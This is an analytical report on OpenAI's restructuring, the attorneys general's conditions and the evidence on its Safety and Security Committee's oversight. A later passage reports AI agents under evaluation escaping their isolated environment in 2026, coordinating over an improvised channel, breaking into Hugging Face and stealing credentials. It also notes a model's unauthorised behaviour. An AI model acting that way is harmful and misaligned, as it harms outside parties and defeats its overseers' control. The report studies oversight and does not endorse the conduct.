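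Three days after the rejection, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the charity, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain cites the article as a reason for caution about what such rights mean, since founders often use similar ones to entrench themselves. So 11 weeks before it announced the reversal, OpenAI was already considering a way for the charity to keep some control, for a reason unrelated to safety.

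### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the charity would keep control of the business, a reversal of the directors' earlier plan. The directors kept most of the plan's financial changes. The business would still become a PBC, with the charity as a large shareholder, and the caps on investors' returns would still be removed. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many competitors.

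Ten days later, on 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, about a petition from a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. The petitioners had complained on 9 April that OpenAI proposed to "eliminate any and all control" by the charity over its core work. The lawyers answered that this was "just not true". They were right by the time they wrote, but the December plan had still been in place when the petitioners complained. The lawyers also described the charity's continued control as "part of the planned structure change" announced in December, although that plan would have given control to the PBC.

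### Who changed the plan

In the May announcement, Taylor wrote that the decision came "after hearing from civic leaders and engaging in constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. Altman gave employees the same explanation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the regulators more credit, stating that OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. OpenAI's own account supports the regulators' claim, though officials tend to take credit for good results.

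The attorneys general also had the most power over the directors. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI published the December plan, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine it. Either office could have taken the charity to court. OpenAI needed to restructure soon to satisfy its investors, so even a lawsuit it eventually won could have seriously harmed the company.

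Campaigners could not block the deal themselves, so they tried to persuade the attorneys general, who could. In April, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* asked them to find out why safeguards that Altman had presented to Congress as important in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024. Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian nonprofits, wanted the company to transfer its charitable assets to an independent charity. The coalition's model was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer whose conversion in the 1990s gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock.

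It is hard to know how much of this reached the directors, because OpenAI did not name the "civic leaders" it had heard from. They may have included its critics, or only friendlier figures such as the labour leader Dolores Huerta, whom the company had appointed in April to a commission advising on its charitable work.

OpenAI did not credit Musk's lawsuit for the directors' decision in May 2025. In March, the judge had refused to block the conversion but offered an early trial, so no court order forced that decision. The case still gave the directors a reason to be careful, because surrendering control would have strengthened the accusation that they had abandoned the charity's purpose. A dozen former employees who supported Musk in court had called the existing structure a "fundamental safeguard", and OpenAI's lawyers quoted that phrase approvingly in the May letter to defend the company.

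By keeping control, the charity also avoided a problem that Musk's bid had created. If it had given up control, the directors would have had to show that it received a fair price, and Musk had just offered a high one. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the bid was a sham, and that even a genuine bid would have been irrelevant because control was not changing hands. The directors therefore had a financial reason to accept what the attorneys general wanted, though this does not prove that they were thinking about the price.

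The lawyers credited the decision to the nonprofit board "after serious deliberation", so the reversal counts as a credited change. But it is weak evidence of independent oversight, because the directors were correcting a plan that OpenAI had announced in their name. There is no public sign that any of them objected before the regulators did. Most likely, the attorneys general made the December plan too risky and the directors chose to settle. Board minutes from early 2025 could change that judgment if they showed directors resisting the nonprofit's loss of control on their own initiative.

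### The conditions for the safety committee

The directors still had to agree on the details with both offices. Before the closing, Taylor's *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* put the charity's future stake at more than $100 billion. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, urged both attorneys general to reject the plan in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, arguing that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

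Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General, 2025) on 27 October. Jennings announced a Statement of No Objection the next day. Both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments, several of them about the SSC. The table compares these commitments with OpenAI's September 2024 description of the committee.

| Subject | September 2024 | October 2025 | New or restated |
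|---|---|---|---|
| Where the SSC sits | On the nonprofit board | On the charity's board, not the PBC's | Restated |
| Power over releases | To delay a release, "along with the full board", until concerns are addressed | To require safeguards or halt a release, even when the risk thresholds allow it | Broader in public, though OpenAI told California that the power already existed |
| Approval | SSC approves a framework with launch criteria | Contract gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions | Contract new; approval described as existing practice |
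| Chair | Kolter, with no rule about other boards | A director of the charity only, who may observe all PBC board and committee meetings | New |
| Information | Briefings and regular reports from management | Chair also receives everything regularly shared with the PBC's directors, plus any extra safety information they get | New |
| Grounds for safety decisions | No rule stated | Only the mission, not shareholders' interests | New rule for the PBC; already the charity's duty |
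| Changes to the SSC's powers | No outside notice | Advance notice to California | New |

The power to halt a release is the hardest to classify as new or existing. OpenAI told California Attorney General Rob Bonta that the Safety and Security Committee already had it, but six months earlier the Preparedness Framework had given the full board the power to reverse management's decisions.

The approval right could matter even more in practice than the power to halt releases, because a model that needs approval cannot launch until the SSC acts. That suits four part-time directors much better than having to intervene in time to stop a launch. But California's memorandum defines the right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and outsiders do not know what that practice was, so it is unclear whether the SSC must approve each launch or only the company's safety procedures.

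The mission-only rule is a strong one for a company with shareholders. Suppose a two-month delay to Heron would cost the PBC $500 million. Its directors could normally weigh that loss against the public benefit of waiting, but on a safety question they are not allowed to consider it. The rule is weakened by the way OpenAI describes its mission, which includes raising money. In a letter to employees in May, Altman argued that the best way to fulfil the mission was to make AI broadly available, and that this required hundreds of billions of dollars. A director who wanted Heron released on time could therefore present a commercial argument as an argument about the mission.

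Keeping Kolter, the committee's chair, off the PBC's board solves only part of the problem of divided loyalties. In its account of the new structure, OpenAI said that every other director of the charity would also join the PBC's board, to avoid "fragmented governance". The other three members of the SSC, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, therefore took on duties to the company whose releases they could halt. A second director had to leave the PBC's board within a year, but under the commitment that director did not have to be an SSC member.

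One clause could help with the committee's lack of staff by requiring the PBC to provide the charity, free of charge, with the employees, research and models it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the charity's board decides. The SSC could use the clause to have PBC engineers repeat Heron's biological weapons tests, though those engineers would still work for the company under review.

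### How a halt could be enforced

In September 2024, the SSC's authority came from a vote of the nonprofit board, and the same directors could reverse that vote without telling anyone. After October 2025, several people could act if the company defied the committee, for example if management released Heron after the SSC had halted it, even if Heron had passed every test.

The charity could sue the PBC under their contract or remove the PBC's directors. Both steps would depend on directors who, apart from Kolter, sat on both boards and might have supported the release. Bonta's office could also act without those directors, because OpenAI agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would resolve disputes under the memorandum. Neither side can end the memorandum alone. Jennings represents the charity's beneficiaries under Delaware law, and told the Financial Times that her office was "not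 shy to go into the courtroom".

The attorneys general would first need to know that something was wrong. OpenAI promised Bonta's office meetings with the charity's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year and with senior PBC managers every quarter, but it did not promise meetings with the SSC. An official could therefore read about Heron's launch in the news without learning that the SSC had tried to stop it.

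California also has less protection against a weakening of the SSC than against a change of control or mission. The charity must give at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission, and must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review the proposal. For a material change to the committee's authority, it must give only "advance notice", with no minimum period and no promise to pay for experts. The memorandum doesn't require the attorney general's consent in either case. It also sets no penalty for a breach, so Bonta would have to ask the court for a remedy.

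Bonta could also reopen the matter if OpenAI had supplied false information, because the California Attorney General's memorandum makes his promise not to object conditional on that information being accurate.

### What the charity gained and lost

The charity received 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion, just behind Microsoft's stake of roughly 27%. It also received a warrant, which is a right to buy more shares at a set price. The warrant pays out if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In return, the charity gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was a fair exchange, because OpenAI has not published the details of the caps or how many shares the warrant covers. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the charity for speed when caution might serve the public better, which could bias the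 SSC's decisions on launches.

The charity's board also lost the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. An independent panel of experts must now verify any announcement of AGI, and Microsoft, whose old contract excluded AGI, keeps some commercial rights through 2032 even if AGI arrives sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The panel is a sensible check on a company that might gain from announcing AGI early, but it takes the decision away from directors whom OpenAI had once presented as the guardians of AGI.

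The charity alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them at any time, but shareholders can also remove up to a third of them in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. If votes follow the size of each holding, removing a director against the charity's wishes would require the votes of Microsoft and more than four-fifths of the shares held by other investors, excluding the charity. That is unlikely over an ordinary disagreement, but it could happen if a safety decision threatened everyone's investment.

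### Strong conditions or empty ones

Jennings said the deal put safety and security first. Chris Coons, a Democratic senator from Delaware, was "thrilled" that a nonprofit remained in control while OpenAI gained the flexibility to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). He was not a detached judge, since he also praised his state's leading role in corporate governance. Bartlett thought the SSC was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the agreement, but said its value would depend on who the members were, how active they were and what ties they had to OpenAI.

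The most persuasive praise came from opponents. Not For Private Gain still considered the restructuring contrary to the charity's mission, but called the result a "substantial improvement" on the December plan. The group thought the SSC's power over safety decisions was the most important gain. It rated the result much less favorably against the old structure, in which the charity controlled the whole business and the mission came first in every decision. For example, the mission-only rule now covers lobbying only when it counts as a safety issue.

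Other critics doubted that the same people could supervise the company and help run it. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of Eyes On OpenAI, saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest", according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. Orson Aguilar, leader of the advocacy group LatinoProsperity, said the charity was still influenced by the business it was meant to oversee. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted a committee with no profit incentive. OpenAI could have met much of this criticism by keeping all four SSC members off the PBC's board, as it did with Kolter.

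Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, called the charity's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the charity had ever imposed its values on the business. At the 2026 trial, an expert witness testified that most of the nonprofits he had examined had less control over their for-profit subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit has (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The witness may well be right about the legal powers, but Weissman's complaint was that the directors did not use them, which better legal clauses cannot fix. The best public counterexample from before the restructuring is the May reversal, which followed prompting by two attorneys general.

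## What can be known about the committee's influence

Weissman's complaint that the directors did not use their powers applies as much to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as to the rest of the board. The best evidence on this comes from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter.

### What Kolter has said

Days after the restructuring closed, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that he declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. He also said that the agreements with the two attorneys general largely confirmed powers the committee already had. This supports what OpenAI told California, although requesting a delay sounds milder than halting a release.

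Kolter gave a fuller answer on 12 May 2026, as a witness in Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript, in which he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the directors had asked questions or wanted more data before a final review, which also delayed the model. He reported no pushback from management. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, also reported the two formal requests.

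Kolter's sworn testimony is the strongest public evidence that the committee changed what OpenAI did, and he was in a position to know. Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring but relied on his testimony to rate OpenAI compliant with its commitment that the committee can halt releases. The delays count as credited changes because a director attributed them to the committee.

The two delays Kolter described are hard to use as evidence because the quoted testimony does not include the models, the dates, the reasons or the length of either delay. He may have been describing a week's wait for one more test or a postponement of several months. OpenAI's lawyers had called him as a witness, and his answer helped their client, so he had no reason to volunteer that a delay was trivial.

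It is also uncertain whether the two formal requests came before or after the restructuring. The committee gained its authority in September 2024, almost 20 months before Kolter testified, and about a third of that time fell after the restructuring. If each request was equally likely to fall on any day, there is an 89% chance that at least one came before the restructuring and a 46% chance that both did. The true chances are probably lower, because OpenAI's models became more dangerous over time and the directors had more reason to step in.

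Kolter spoke of requests both times, although OpenAI had announced that the committee had the authority to delay releases. The committee may prefer to request a delay even if it can order one.

### Two explanations for the silence

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien in November 2025 that the commitments on safety could be "a really big deal" or "just be the words on paper". He thought nobody knew yet which. Calvin had his own dispute with OpenAI, which had served him with a subpoena at his home during the Musk case, but his uncertainty was reasonable because no delay requested by the committee had become public at the time, and there were two plausible explanations for that.

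The committee might work mainly through private questions. Suppose Kolter asks for the raw results of biological weapons tests on Heron, a hypothetical model. Staff need another week to assemble them, which delays the launch, and Altman announces that the team wants more time. After a few episodes like this, staff might run the extra tests before the directors ask, so the committee's influence would become harder to see as it grew.

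Alternatively, the committee might approve what management shows it. Management would present a finished model, a favourable recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group and a launch date, and the four part-time directors would ask some polite questions and agree. This could happen without bad faith, because directors who depend on management for information will usually get information that supports management's plan.

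The public would see much the same thing either way, a launch followed by a system card. The differences would lie mostly inside the company:

| Evidence | If the committee works through questions | If it approves what it is shown |
|---|---|---|
| Launch dates | Some move after directors ask for data | They move only when staff or managers want more time |
| Papers prepared for the committee | Staff add material that directors asked for last time | Little changes from one launch to the next |
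| Minutes | Requests, conditions and follow-up | Presentations followed by approval |
| Serious incidents | Directors had heard the earlier warnings | Directors learn of the problem afterwards |
| Memories of former staff | They changed plans because of the committee | They regarded its review as a formality |

Kolter's testimony fits the top row of the table, in the column for a committee that asks questions. But he was describing his own committee, and there is no public evidence yet for the other rows. The launches of 2025 are consistent with both explanations. The directors had an obvious reason to question staff closely about models that OpenAI treated as a high biological risk, but they may never have heard of the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Most likely, the committee paid close attention to a few launches and very little to the rest.

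The absence of publicly known interventions is some evidence that the committee has not intervened, but it is far from proof, and its strength depends on how often interventions become public. Suppose each intervention has a 30% chance of becoming public and the committee has intervened three times. The chance that all three stay hidden is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If the committee had never intervened, there would be none to discover, so the absence of known interventions is roughly three times as likely in that case as it is with three interventions. Someone who initially considered the two cases equally likely should now put the chance that the committee had been active at about one in four.

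With ten interventions, the chance that all of them stay hidden falls below 3%. The absence of known interventions is therefore much stronger evidence against a committee that intervenes constantly than against one that intervenes occasionally.

The 30% figure is invented and now looks too high, because Kolter described two formal requests and many informal delays, none of which outsiders had been able to attribute to the committee. If the chance of publicity were 5%, three interventions would all stay hidden 86% of the time, and we could infer almost nothing from the lack of public reports. The calculation also assumes that each intervention becomes public independently of the others, but one confidentiality rule covers them all, and one witness can disclose several at once, as Kolter did.

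This reasoning could also excuse an idle committee, which could claim that its best work was confidential. If outsiders never counted silence against the committee, they could never conclude that it was idle. Only the committee's own records, or testimony from people who attended its meetings, could show whether it was idle or working confidentially.

### Who could open the records

Shareholders of an ordinary Delaware company can sometimes obtain internal board records. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect a company's books. Boeing shareholders used it to obtain internal board documents after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and then sued the directors for failing to oversee safety.

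The Delaware Court of Chancery drew on those documents in its 2021 opinion, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss safety and had no procedure requiring managers to report safety problems to it. The judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed the claim against the directors to proceed. They settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, so the court never held a trial on the allegations.

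On paper, OpenAI was better organised than Boeing, with a safety committee, a chair who understood the technology and a promise of regular reports. The Boeing documents were valuable because they showed what the directors had done in practice. The equivalents at OpenAI would be the SSC's minutes, the papers it received before each launch and its correspondence with management.

If a company hands over its full board minutes and safety hardly appears in them, a judge may infer that the directors hardly discussed it. An OpenAI blog post that leaves out the Safety and Security Committee doesn't support the same kind of inference, because the company has no duty to mention the committee there.

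Shareholders in OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) could make a Section 220 request for its board papers, perhaps including messages from the SSC. They would probably not get the committee's own minutes, because the SSC belongs to the charity, which has no shareholders who could make such a request. The PBC would have many more shareholders after a stock market listing, which Not For Private Gain says OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. Delaware narrowed the Section 220 inspection right in 2025, but it still covers board minutes.

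The attorneys general of California and Delaware have more power over the charity, since they can investigate it and demand its records. But their incentives differ from those of shareholders, and they may use damaging minutes to negotiate a private correction, whereas a shareholder will put them in a lawsuit, where reporters can read them. The public has still not seen the written consent that California's attorney general quoted, and Not For Private Gain found nothing public about what the two offices discuss in their regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders.

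The public has learned more from private lawsuits. Without Musk's case, Kolter might never have disclosed the two requests. But the parties to a lawsuit ask about what matters to their case, and Musk's claims about the for-profit business did not depend on which models the committee had delayed. A family suing over harm from a particular model might have a stronger reason to ask what the committee knew about that model before its launch.

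OpenAI can also publish the information voluntarily. Under its agreements with the attorneys general, the PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain asked the company to use the first report to explain when the SSC had delayed or halted a release and how staff had told the committee about safety incidents. The group also asked what money and staff the committee had, and whether it had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

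Some of these subjects are sensitive, but OpenAI could name the model, the month and the length of each of the two delays without helping anyone make a weapon. Those details would be enough to compare Kolter's testimony with what the company told customers at the time.

### Who got the credit in 2026

OpenAI openly slowed down several times in 2026, which makes that year a useful contrast. The trouble began in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers and stole credentials, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

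There were warnings before the incident. The agents had been exchanging messages over an improvised channel since 12 May. On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity with the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". In early July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The company has said the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the incident. It has not said whether the directors knew about any of the warnings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee was questioning management at the time or heard about the problems afterwards.

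The models had not been released, so the SSC's best-known power, to delay a launch, was of no use. The committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models. But in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, an undated public conversation, Kolter had said that systems used only inside AI companies would not be the chief concern in the near future. He worried more about powerful models that anyone could use or misuse. He was giving his personal opinion, and he admitted to great uncertainty and urged people to keep updating their views as the technology changed. His view was common, but it may help explain why the SSC paid more attention to launches than to experiments, if it did.

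In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* attributes the pauses to the break-in and to internal tests suggesting that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

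A month later, OpenAI shelved a version called GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at finishing tasks and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Five days before the announcement, Altman had told the United Nations Security Council, "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past" (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026).

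The public credit for the pause and the shelved model therefore went to the company, its researchers and a manager. The SSC may have asked for either, but Not For Private Gain, which studied OpenAI's announcements about the August pause, was still asking in September how the committee had used its authority. OpenAI was willing to say publicly that it had delayed a model for safety, but it tended to describe such decisions as its own. Kolter's testimony shows that the directors could be behind a delay without the public knowing, so the lack of credit to the committee for the launches of 2024 and 2025 is weaker evidence against its influence than it first appears.

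The September assessment also contains evidence to the contrary. OpenAI had promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but the text was 17 months old and did not mention the SSC's power to require safeguards. It also contained no safeguards for models with Critical capabilities, even though OpenAI had classified Astra as having them. The company said in August that it would update the framework. Directors pressing management hard might have obtained those safeguards before a model needed them. But the directors may have asked and been told to wait, and Not For Private Gain could not find out whether they had.

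The group also counted six of the charity's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Calvin and the other writers are campaigners in a long-standing dispute with the company, but most of these points rest on OpenAI's own documents.

### A new member and a letter from former staff

Paul Christiano joined the committee in the same month. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of an irreversible catastrophe of this kind at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that the figures were subjective. A director who says this in public is unlikely to approve launches just to avoid conflict. Christiano also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members took the problem. This is favourable evidence from someone with high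 standards, but he was only just joining the committee and did not describe its earlier work.

His appointment also strengthened the committee's position because, according to the OpenAI Foundation, he attends the PBC's board only as a non-voting observer. He is therefore the second SSC member, after Kolter, who owes no duty to the company's shareholders. That is more such members than the agreements with the attorneys general required.

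The Safety and Security Committee does poorly on Christiano's own test, which is whether results can be verified externally, as long as its proceedings are secret. As a director, Christiano has a legal right to inspect the charity's records, so he can find out which models Kolter meant, but he would need the board's agreement to tell anyone else.

In October three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that an investigation had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out about safety.

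Whoever is right about the dismissals, such fear could deprive the directors of direct contact with staff. Mikita Balesni gave a rare account of that contact. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and he said he did so "in coordination and discussion with board members" as well as senior executives. If his account is accurate, at least some directors were talking to researchers well below the top of the company, as a committee that works by asking questions would do. He did not say whether those directors sat on the SSC, and colleagues who saw him dismissed may be more hesitant to have such conversations.

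In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models, to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups, and to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. They were especially worried that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR. In November OpenAI named METR one of the four groups in its pilot of on-site assessments. Altman had made his promise before the letter, so the pilot does not show that the committee acted on the letter.
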